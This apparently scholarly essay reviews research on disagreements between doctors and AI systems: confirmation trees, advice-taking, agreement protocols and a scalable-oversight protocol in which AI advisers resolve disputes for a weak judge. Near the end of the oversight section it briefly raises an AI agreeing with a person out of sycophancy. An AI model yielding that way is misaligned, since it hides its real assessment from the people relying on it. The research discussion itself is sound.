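Kempt and Nagel start with two doctors who disagree. Each can give reasons, challenge the other's and change their mind. Diagnostic software gives an answer that arguments can't change, and a doctor who adjusts its settings until the answer looks sensible no longer has the check it was meant to provide. So a doctor who disagrees with the software must either adopt a diagnosis they can't justify or reject a usually accurate result without being able to say what is wrong with it.

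Kempt and Nagel compare this to a case where a doctor asks a trusted colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before explaining why. They think the doctor could not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

Part of this argument is out of date, because a language model can now defend a diagnosis, respond to an objection and withdraw its answer. But its stated reasons may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and the argument is still right that nobody can hold the model responsible for a mistake.

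The rule works only if the doctor goes first. Kempt and Nagel's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) anticipates that some doctors will look at the AI's answer and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. To prevent this, it suggests appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule gives up some of the AI's speed, and they make an exception for places with no doctors, where an AI diagnosis may be the only one available.

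Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor and an AI can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and a doctor who can't see the AI's reasons can't tell whether that has happened. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to require another doctor every time, which would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI.

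A radiologist and software can agree and both be wrong, as they were in 145 of their 350 agreements in Jung and colleagues' study. A hospital with limited staff can still justify having a second doctor review disputed cases first if it calculates that the doctor's time does more good there than on agreed cases.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, which is very close to the rule of disagreement.

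1. A human and an AI judge the case independently, without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second human judges the case, and that answer is final.

At least one human therefore backs every final decision. To work out how accurate the tree is on a yes-or-no question, let p_H be the chance that a human is right and p_A the chance that the AI is right. Assume that both humans are equally accurate and that everyone's errors are independent. The tree then reaches the right answer in three ways:

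- The first human and the AI are both right: p_H·p_A.
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong and the second human is right: p_H²(1 − p_A).
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right and the second human is right: p_H·p_A(1 − p_H).

The accuracy of the tree is the sum of the three. With humans who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, it is

0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%.

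The first human and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases. The first human is wrong in 24 of every 38 disputed cases but only 6 of every 62 agreed ones, so a second human's time is much better spent on the disputes. This answers most of Jongsma and Sand's objection as long as errors are independent. If the first human and the AI tend to be wrong about the same cases, someone still needs to check a random sample of the cases they agree on.

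In this example the tree is more accurate than a single human (70%) or a majority vote of three humans (78.4%). It also uses an average of 1.38 people per case, compared with 2.42 for the majority vote if the third voter votes only when the first two disagree.

Whether it beats the AI alone depends on how good the AI is. The tree overturns the AI only when both humans contradict it. In 100 cases, they do so correctly 9.8 times (0.7² × 0.2) and wrongly 7.2 times (0.3² × 0.8), which is a net gain of 2.6. As the AI improves, the first number shrinks and the second grows. They are equal when

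p_A = p_H² / (p_H² + (1 − p_H)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84.5%.

The same fraction gives the chance that two independent humans are right when they agree, and an AI more reliable than that does better alone. For humans who are right 90% of the time, the limit is 98.8%, so the tree can improve on much more reliable AIs when the humans are skilled.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular procedure. A human and an AI together do better than either alone only if enough disagreements end in favour of whoever was right. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are. Hiding the AI's answer, as the tree does, should reduce this problem, because people can't defer to an answer they haven't seen.

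The 84.5% limit also depends on the two humans making unrelated mistakes, which is an optimistic assumption for people with the same training. If the second human repeats the first one's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise, the two are right only about 75% of the time when they agree. The tree's accuracy then falls to 76.3%, below that of the AI alone.

Real data look more like this second case. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the tree on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree beat a three-person majority by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets. In five of them, people's answers were more like each other's than like the AI's. Someone who chooses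 the tree over such an AI therefore needs a reason other than average accuracy, such as wanting a person to be responsible for each decision.

The tree does let an organisation choose which mistakes it would rather make. If the AI's cut-off is so low that it calls every scan suspicious, a woman gets the all-clear only when both humans think her scan is normal. If the cut-off is so high that the AI never flags anything, she is recalled only when both humans think her scan is suspicious. Cut-offs in between trade missed cancers against false alarms more gradually.

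Campagner and colleagues also describe two rules that need no third judge. One counts a case as positive only if the human and the AI both label it positive, and it can beat the human alone when the disease is rare. The other counts a case as positive if either labels it positive, and it can beat the AI alone when the disease is common.

### Compared with AI advice

In most organisations that use AI, the AI recommends and a person decides, rather than the tree or the AI alone deciding. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with this arrangement on 10 datasets, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest.

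Berger and colleagues only simulated the tree in these experiments. They took the answers that people had given without AI help, formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared those decisions with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. The simulated tie-breakers didn't know that a case was disputed, so only real arbitration, such as in breast screening, can show how people behave when they know there is a dispute.

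The tree was more accurate on all 10 datasets, with gains ranging from almost nothing for beer reviews to 6.6 points for hotel reviews. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Berger and colleagues report tie-breaks in 22% to 49% of cases, although their table of costs implies 20% for expert endoscopists.

The two arrangements differed in what happened after a disagreement.

| | Person with AI advice ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
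|---|---|---|
| **AI right, first human wrong** (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| **AI wrong, first human right** (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who receive advice that contradicts their own answer mostly keep their answer, whether or not the advice is correct. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend and sides with a correct AI twice as often. But the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so tie-breakers repeat the AI's mistake more than half the time. By these averages, the tree gains about 7.8 points in the first row and loses about 4.3 in the second, a net gain of about 3.5 points. This is somewhat smaller than the pooled gain, which comes from a separate statistical model.

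The figure of 34% may also make people look more stubborn than they are. In four datasets, one group worked with advice and another without it, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how many people had changed their minds. They set the inferred rate to zero where it fell outside the possible range.

### The signal detection model

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to ask whether people take too little advice or take the wrong advice. Let HR, the hit rate, be the share of correct opposing advice that people accept, and let FAR, the false alarm rate, be the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. The accuracy of the advice arrangement is then

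p_H·p_A + p_H(1 − p_A)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_A·HR.

Two further quantities separate skill from habit:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR) and c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive c means that they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means that they tend to accept it.

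With the pooled rates of 34% and 20%, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63, so people are poor at telling good advice from bad and reject most of it. In the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, the advice arrangement would be right 75.4% of the time. To match the tree's 82.6% with no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, people would need a d′ of about 1.05.

Real tie-breakers didn't reach that level either. They sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. They were barely better than advised people at separating right AI answers from wrong ones. They mainly sided with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in 77% of cases overall. At these rates, the tree would lose its advantage if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements.

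These averages cover very different tasks. For book reviews, people had almost no bias for or against advice, and they could have matched the tree only by getting better at telling good advice from bad. For hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so accepting more advice would have been enough.

In a second comparison, Berger and colleagues tested the tree against 16 conditions in which people received explanations or other information along with the AI's answer. The tree did better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. All three used hotel reviews. In one of them, people saw the AI's answer with a statement of how accurate it was and beat the tree by 6 points. A tie-breaker who can hardly do the task decides almost at random, and telling people to trust a much better AI takes less effort.

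The AI systems behind these results are old and include a support vector machine for hotel reviews, a regression model for rearrest, ResNet image networks for skin lesions, the RoBERTa text classifier for beer and book reviews, and ChatGPT 3.5 for news headlines. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. Today's stronger systems will be more reliable than two humans who agree on more tasks, and on those tasks the tree will do worse than the AI alone. The tree's advantage over the advice arrangement could still grow if people keep rejecting two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicts them.

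### Which disagreements to escalate

The tree sends every disagreement to a second human. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose looking at the reasons first. They gave 600 online comments to five copies of a language model, each told to emphasise a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove the comment and wrote a justification. Software then measured how similar the justifications were. The last column of the table shows how much human raters had disagreed about the same comments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

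| Justifications | Decisions | What to do | Comments | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | Accept the decision | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Agree | Accept it and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Different | Disagree | Seek more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Disagree | Escalate to a human | 76 | 0.78 |

If the copies describe a comment in the same way but reach different decisions, they probably weigh values differently, and more information won't settle that. If they describe it differently, they may be missing context. Other rules can override the table. A high-risk or legally sensitive comment goes to a human even if all the copies agree, and a low-risk one may not be worth escalating when they disagree.

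The data only partly support this scheme. Human disagreement was almost the same in the last two rows, so there is little reason to treat them differently. The scheme would automatically accept the 24 comments in the first row, but people disagreed about them nearly as much as about the comments it would hold back. Agreement seems safer when it rests on different reasons.

In a larger test on 1,000 comments, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) found that the four categories identified the most contested comments better than the similarity of the justifications alone. The categories scored 0.59 and similarity scored 0.51 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But all the disagreement was between copies of one model, and the test was whether it matched disagreement between people, so neither study shows when an AI is wrong about a fact.

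The distinction is still useful when a doctor and an AI disagree. For Pozzi and colleagues' patient with a clot in the lung, only the treatment is in dispute, so another radiologist's reading would not help, but the patient's own view of the risks might. If the doctor and the AI read the scan differently, earlier images may settle the matter without a senior doctor. Escalation makes sense if they still disagree after that and the answer would change the patient's care, since the size of a disagreement alone is a poor guide, as Tan and colleagues found.

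### Who should break the tie

The tie-breaker's skill matters a lot. Berger and colleagues split people into three equal groups by their accuracy without AI, and compared the tree with giving the first person AI advice.

| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

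The figures are differences in percentage points. With a weak tie-breaker, the tree does worse than advice for all three groups. Berger and colleagues therefore recommend letting junior staff judge first and saving the best people for the disputes, which are a minority of cases. Many hospitals already use senior doctors this way.

Another AI would be a faster and cheaper tie-breaker, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which covers questions about topics such as deception and bias, reports a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. A second AI is thus more likely than a person to repeat the first AI's error. A second doctor is likewise more likely to repeat the first doctor's, so neither is a neutral judge. Using a second AI also removes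 the guarantee that a human backs every decision.

Human tie-breakers add to the workload. Across the 10 datasets, the tree needed about a third of an extra judgment per case. With a pooled gain of 4.45 points over the advice arrangement, that works out to seven or eight extra judgments for each additional correct decision. The extra work seems worthwhile if it could prevent a missed melanoma, but excessive if it would only prevent a misread beer review.

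### Delay, and what the third judge should see

A second opinion also takes time. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a clot in the lung needs prompt treatment, so waiting for another doctor could harm the patient. They add that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves the clot, and leave the team with three opinions. The tree avoids a third opinion only because its questions have two possible answers. When there are more options, a hospital has to decide beforehand whether the third judge may pick one that neither side proposed, and what staff should do while they wait.

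It also has to decide whether to tell the tie-breaker who said what. The calculations for the tree assume that the tie-breaker doesn't know the earlier answers and so can't copy them. In the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, a tie-breaker who copies the first doctor half the time, perhaps out of respect for a senior colleague, makes the tree less accurate than the AI alone. One who copies the AI half the time lowers the tree's accuracy only from 82.6% to 81.3%.

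Kempt and Nagel's rule requires the opposite, because it is meant to let two doctors discuss their reasons. A blind tie-breaker might also overlook the small patch that caused the dispute. Hospitals can get some of the benefits of both approaches by working in stages. The third judge first records an answer, then sees the disputed spot and the case for each reading without being told its source. The doctors talk only after that. Hospitals that log the judge's answer at each stage can later check whether seeing the arguments made the judge more accurate or only more likely to agree with a colleague.

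## The view that both should revise until they agree

A radiologist and an AI system that disagree could each treat the other's answer as evidence and revise their own. If they keep exchanging estimates until the gap is small enough, they are following an agreement protocol. Philosophers have long argued about whether two people who disagree should bring their views closer together. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how long the exchange can last and what the two sides learn from it.

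### Peer disagreement

The philosophical debate usually starts with two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One concludes that they owe $43 each and the other $45. In the past, they have been right equally often. On the equal-weight view, which Christensen and Adam Elga defended in 2007, each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely. Neither can treat the disagreement itself as a sign that the other made a mistake, because the other has just as much reason to blame them.

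On the steadfast view, someone who has added up the bill correctly may stick to their answer. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that what people should believe depends on what their evidence supports, and a friend's mistake doesn't change what the bill adds up to. This is true but hard to use as advice, because a wrong sum feels just like a right one to the person who did it. The equal-weight view has limits too. If the friend's answer were $450, more than the whole bill, it would be silly to meet halfway.

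Elga counts somebody as your peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken when you disagree. By that test, the software in Goh and colleagues' Singapore study was nearly a peer of the consultants, since it was right in just over half of its disagreements with them. But whichever of them had flagged the scan was usually right, so a consultant who always gave the software equal weight would have trusted it too little when only the software had flagged the scan and far too much when only the consultant had.

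A radiologist and an AI system also rarely have the same evidence. How much each should revise its answer then depends less on whether they are peers than on how much new information the other's answer provides.

### Combining two probabilities

Suppose the radiologist puts the chance that a patch is cancer at 0.3 and the AI puts it at 0.8. The simplest way to give the two estimates equal weight is to average them, which gives 0.55.

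Averaging is not what probability theory recommends if the two have independent evidence. Suppose both would have said 0.5 before they looked at anything. The radiologist's 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, and the AI's 0.8 to odds of 4 to 1. The rule for combining them is

combined odds = (radiologist's odds × AI's odds) / prior odds.

The division is necessary because both estimates already include the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. Here the prior odds are 1 to 1, so dividing by them changes nothing, and the combined odds are 12 to 7, a probability of about 0.63. The AI's evidence was stronger, so this result is closer to the AI's estimate of 0.8 than the average of the two estimates is.

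The prior can matter more than either estimate. If only 10% of such patches are cancer, 0.3 and 0.8 are both well above the prior, so both parties found evidence of cancer. The same rule now gives about 0.94, which is higher than either estimate, whereas an average always lies between the two.

But if both parties reacted to the same bright spot in the same image, multiplying their odds counts the spot twice, and something like an average may be more sensible. Real cases tend to fall somewhere between separate and shared evidence, and the numbers 0.3 and 0.8 don't show where, so the parties have a reason to keep talking instead of applying a formula once.

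### Aumann's agreement theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, two people cannot agree to disagree. There are four conditions:

- They have a common prior, meaning that they would have assigned the same probabilities to everything before either learned anything about the case.
- They are rational, in the sense that they update by Bayes' rule without mistakes.
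- They report their estimates honestly.
- Their estimates are common knowledge. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

If all four hold, the two estimates must be equal, even if neither person has any idea what the other's evidence is.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can reach the agreement the theorem describes by taking turns announcing their current estimates, provided the number of possible situations is finite. A standard textbook example, adapted to the mammogram, shows how. The patch has nine equally likely explanations, numbered 1 to 9, of which 3 and 4 are cancer. The software can tell only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the true explanation, and the radiologist can tell only which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. The true explanation is 1.

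1. The software has narrowed it down to 1–3 and announces 1/3.
2. The radiologist has narrowed it down to 1–4. The software would have announced 1/3 for 4–6 as well, so the radiologist has learned nothing new and announces 1/2.
3. From this the software can infer that the explanation lies in 1–4. It already knew that, and it announces 1/3 again.
4. If the software had started with 4–6, it would now know that the explanation is 4 and would have announced 1. Because it repeated 1/3, the radiologist can rule out 4 and also announces 1/3.

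The software's number never changed, but repeating it gave the radiologist the missing information. They would also have reached the final 1/3 by sharing all their information.

People don't usually revise their estimates in conversation the way this view requires. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. If the conditions hold, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% he might offer out of politeness. His next estimate will draw on everything he knows plus her answer, and if she expected that better-informed estimate to differ from her own, she should already have changed hers.

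Aaronson at first suspected that real people keep disagreeing because the conversation would take too long, but proved that it need not. To bring two such people within ε of each other, except with probability δ, takes a number of messages of order

1/(δε²),

however much each of them knows. Short messages of two bits each are enough. The calculations are a bigger obstacle. Aaronson also designed a version for agents with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which for ε = δ = 0.1 is a billion. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

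With length ruled out, the common prior looks like the weakest assumption. Aaronson points out that it is surprisingly hard to dismiss for people. If two people's priors differ because of their schooling or their friends, we can ask why they differed before those influences, perhaps going all the way back to their genes. It is odd for someone to be confident in an opinion they would have rejected with slightly different DNA. But a radiologist and a program have no shared starting point to go back to. A hospital can correct the program's estimates for the clinic's base rate, but it can't easily find every other assumption the program picked up from its data.

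### Agreement protocols for imperfect reasoners

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, dropped both the common prior and perfect rationality. Their example is a doctor who notices how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to enter into a computer, and a model trained on far more patients than the doctor will ever see. The two work through a long series of cases. Each case goes as follows:

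1. The model and the doctor each see their own information about the patient.
2. The model states a probability.
3. The doctor replies with a probability, which can take the model's into account.
4. They continue in turn until two successive numbers differ by no more than ε.
5. Both find out the truth, and the next case begins.

In place of rationality, Collina and colleagues require "conversation calibration". Take all the cases in which the doctor has just said 30% and the model answers 60%. In 60% of them, the patient must turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and in every round, and the doctor's replies must meet the matching condition. For the model, the requirement in round k is

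Σ 1[m_k = v] · 1[h_(k−1) = v′] · (m_k − y) = 0 for all v and v′.

The sum runs over all cases that lasted until round k. The model's number is m_k, the doctor's previous number is h_(k−1), and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Each bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Only cases with a given pair of numbers therefore count toward the sum, and the formula tests whether the model's errors cancel out across those cases.

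This condition partly settles the philosophers' dispute. A steadfast doctor who stays at 30% meets it only if 30% of those patients are ill both when the model's estimate is 20% and when it is 80%. The doctor may therefore ignore the model only if its estimate adds nothing to what the doctor knows. A doctor who always splits the difference meets the condition only if the average matches the share of patients who are ill. How far to move depends on track records and can differ from one pair of estimates to another.

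It also limits the length of the conversation. Suppose the model says 0.5 for a group of patients and the doctor, correctly calibrated, revises this to 0.7. Then 70% of the group are ill. The average squared error is 0.25 for the model's number and 0.21 for the doctor's, an improvement of 0.04, which is the square of the gap between them. So every reply that differs by more than ε improves the average squared error on those cases by more than ε². If a share δ of all cases is still unresolved after K rounds, the total improvement is at least K·δ·ε². Squared error can't improve by more than 1, and therefore

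K ≤ 1/(ε²δ).

With ε = δ = 0.1, nine in ten conversations end within 1,000 rounds, and the final estimates are on average more accurate than either party's first estimate.

No doctor will exchange 1,000 numbers about one patient, but 1,000 is a worst-case limit and is often far too high. A calibrated first estimate has an average squared error of at most 0.25, which cuts the limit to 250. In a screening clinic where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, that error is below 0.006, so the same argument gives a limit of about six rounds. The tolerance would need to be tighter there, though, because estimates of 0.5% and 9% count as agreement when ε is 0.1, yet many radiologists would recall a woman with a 9% estimate and not one with a 0.5% estimate.

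The doctor and the model can also exchange proposed actions, such as "biopsy" or "check again in six months". They stop when each considers the other's proposal at most ε worse than their own, on a scale from 0 to 1 of how much the doctor values the possible results. Each round of disagreement brings an improvement of order ε instead of ε², so the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values. This limit does not depend on how many diseases the patient might have, whereas the limit for exchanged probabilities grows with the number of outcomes.

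All these limits hold for most cases in a long series but are not guaranteed for any particular patient. To guarantee agreement on a single case, Collina and colleagues must again assume a common prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning. The limits are then 3,000 rounds for probabilities and 151 for actions.

The protocol's requirements are hard to meet in a hospital. A software procedure can keep any existing model calibrated during conversations, but it can't do the same for a doctor. Both parties must also learn the truth about every case, which they don't for most rejected alerts in breast screening. The series of cases may have to be very long, too. When the parties exchange actions, the number of cases that Collina and colleagues prove sufficient grows with 1/(ε²δ²) and with the fifth power of the number of actions. With three actions and ε = δ = 0.1, those two factors alone come to 2.4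 million cases. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

### Agreeing without learning anything

Two parties can agree immediately and still miss what they could have worked out together. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits. Suppose each bit is whether a scan shows a spot. One party has seen only last year's scan, the other has seen only today's, and they want to know whether anything has changed. Each scan had an even chance of showing a spot, independently of the other.

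Both parties say 0.5, so they agree in the first round and the conversation ends without either learning anything. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer for certain. Neither made a mistake, and all of Aumann's conditions hold. But each party's fact helps answer the final question only when combined with the other's, and a probability for that question can't convey such a fact.

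*Collaborative Prediction* identifies a condition that rules out such cases. Whenever some rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, at least one party must be able to beat a constant guess alone, if only slightly. The spot example fails this test because each scan alone is useless. The condition holds for rules that add up points for each piece of information either party has, such as the patient's age or the density of the patch. Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties keep learning from their own data and from the other's last message, their final predictions are in the long run at least as accurate as those of the best such rule, although neither sees the other's data.

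The two parties need the back-and-forth to reach the best joint estimate. In one constructed case, each party's best first estimate and the best joint estimate all follow simple points systems, yet no formula applied to the two first estimates matches the joint one. So a hospital that merges a radiologist's score and a program's score just once, by any formula, can lose information that a longer exchange would recover.

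The guarantee can still be of very little use. For the two scans, the best points system also gives 0.5, so the parties meet the standard without learning anything. Radiologists often need to judge whether a patch has changed, and the remedy is simple when they can describe the evidence. They should say "there was a scar here last year" as well as giving a lower number. Exchanging only estimates makes more sense when the evidence is hard to put into words or enter into a computer.

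### More questions and more parties

So far there has been one person, one AI system and one question. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks what happens when N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree on M tasks without starting from a common prior. If D is the number of possible states of the world, the communication needed is at most of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

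and in the worst case at least of order MN² log(1/ε).

In the lower limit, doubling the number of tasks doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The upper limit rises much faster, since doubling the number of agents multiplies its second term by 128. D is also enormous for any realistic problem, because 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion states. D doesn't appear in Aaronson's limit, where the agents share a prior from the start. Agents with different priors may first have to find a common one, which can mean going through the states.

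The two limits are so far apart that they give little idea of how much effort agreement takes in a typical case. The lower limit matters more because better engineering can't remove it. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the final version of the paper, concludes that once there are enough tasks or agents, no amount of computing power or rationality avoids this effort. The lower limit is tiny for a radiologist and a program with one question about one scan, but it becomes a problem for anyone who wants many people and AI systems to agree on everything. A hospital would do better to seek agreement only on the few questions where it affects a patient's care.

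### Making language models usable partners

A language model can take part in such an exchange only if its probabilities are meaningful. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of AI agents that had to find their way through a small maze. Each agent saw a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. Before each move, the agents exchanged four messages, which contained either a proposed move or a probability for each possible move.

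In theory, exchanging probabilities should work better, because a proposed action doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports it. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which two perfect reasoners who exchange only actions repeat the first speaker's choice forever. With three pieces of evidence, that choice differs from the best one a quarter of the time. If they exchange exact probabilities, each message adds one more piece of evidence until they have combined all of it. Exchanging actions therefore has a lower limit on the number of rounds, but it can also end in agreement sooner because the messages carry less information.

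With real language models, the advantage mostly disappeared. For three of the four models tested, stated probabilities helped no more than proposed moves did, and for the fourth they helped only slightly more. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct each message, using the model's stated probabilities and the previous message. The correction can undo both overconfidence and a tendency to echo the other agent. After four rounds, every model solved at least twice as many mazes with the corrected probabilities as with the raw ones.

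Part of this gain came from the layout of the mazes, which ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so 97% of correct moves went down or right. A crude rule replaced the model's answer with equal chances of down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better, so it had probably learned a little more.

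Agents did worst when they passed on their whole response, including their reasoning. Two models tested this way solved almost no mazes, although one of them could solve more than 85% when it saw the full map. This suggests that more talk doesn't necessarily mean more shared information, at least for these models, which newer ones have since overtaken. No people took part, and a doctor may make better use of a written explanation than a small language model does.

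### Looking for the point of disagreement

Another way to reach agreement is to look for the specific claim that divides the two sides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used this idea in a protocol for a weak judge that has to rely on two stronger advisers. The judge and both advisers were AI models. The protocol is based partly on human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties settle a dispute themselves.

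Two advisers first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the "crux", the disputed premise or step of reasoning that the answer depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. In a debate, by contrast, each adviser has to defend its first answer to the end.

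Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in the sciences and other graduate-level subjects, on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
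| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge with two independent advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by about 13 points, but debate was a weak baseline. Since exactly one of the two advisers was right in each case, choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Always following the better adviser would have beaten the new protocol overall, but that requires knowing from past cases which adviser is better. Only the second pair scored higher by talking than its stronger member did alone.

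The judge had little effect on the outcome, because the advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions and, in the cases checked, the judge accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. The protocol therefore does well when the adviser who is right persuades the other, and badly when both settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". On the hardest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64% of the time before it talked to GPT-4o, but the judge was right only about 38% of the time afterwards. With stronger judges, the protocol did about 3 or 4 points worse than debate, perhaps because a good judge can learn from watching two sides attack each other's arguments.

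Jiang and colleagues attribute the successes to good calibration. They found that the advisers' confidence matched the outcome well when they ended up with the right answer and badly when they ended up with the wrong one. But any adviser that always sounds confident will show this pattern. On their scale, where 0 is a perfect score, constant high confidence scores 0.06 when the answer is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so its stated confidence seems to have revealed very little about whether it was right and given its partner no good reason to change an answer or keep it.

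These advisers are much weaker than today's best models, and Jiang and colleagues assume that both are honestly looking for the right answer. When one party is a person, the AI may also agree out of sycophancy, which only experiments with people can properly test. In either case, the judge should see both original answers and a record of who switched and why, because the final agreement looks the same whether the better-informed party won the argument or gave in.

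## The view that some disagreements should stay open

If two parties keep talking until they agree, they may lose sight of why they differed. Pozzi and colleagues argue that a doctor and an AI system needn't always resolve their disagreements, because a disagreement can point to real uncertainty about the patient.

### The patient with a small lung clot

The argument centers on an invented patient, a 75-year-old with a small lung clot, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding. The patient comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The hospital has used PE-TER, a hypothetical AI system, for over five years, and it performs about as well as doctors. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, recommends close monitoring without drugs.

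Real doctors disagree about such patients too. In *Risk for Recurrent Venous Thromboembolism in Patients With Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, a study at 18 sites, doctors withheld blood thinners from people who had small lung clots but no clots in their legs. Within 90 days, 3.1% had a new clot, according to Links Medicus' *A prospective cohort study showed a 3.1% risk for recurrent venous thromboembolism* (2021). McKenna, an editor at a medical news service, took this higher-than-expected rate as a reason to treat. Veeva's description of a British trial, *Stopping Anticoagulation for Isolated or Incidental Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, cites other data in which withholding treatment was safe and treatment often caused complications.

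Another trial that compares the two options was still recruiting in May 2026, according to DataLookout's *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients*. Its results may not settle this case because, according to the trial-listing site Power, it excludes people with severe kidney problems or a high risk of bleeding.

### Objections to the other answers

Pozzi and colleagues object that people who argue for deferring to AI are too quick to treat a system that performs well as an expert. Accuracy is a natural measure for a diagnosis but a poor one for a treatment recommendation, which also has to suit what the patient cares about. PE-TER may also have had little relevant data to learn from. In Rouleau (2023), doctors initially gave blood thinners to all but six of 229 lower-risk outpatients with small lung clots. A system trained on such records would have almost no evidence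 about patients who were monitored instead of treated.

Pozzi and colleagues complain that laws and guidelines give people the authority to override an AI without specifying when they should use it. People can then reject good advice simply because they dislike machines. The paper cites the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at an English theme park, which seriously injured five people after someone overrode a computerised safety system. It acknowledges that similar cases with medical AI are poorly documented.

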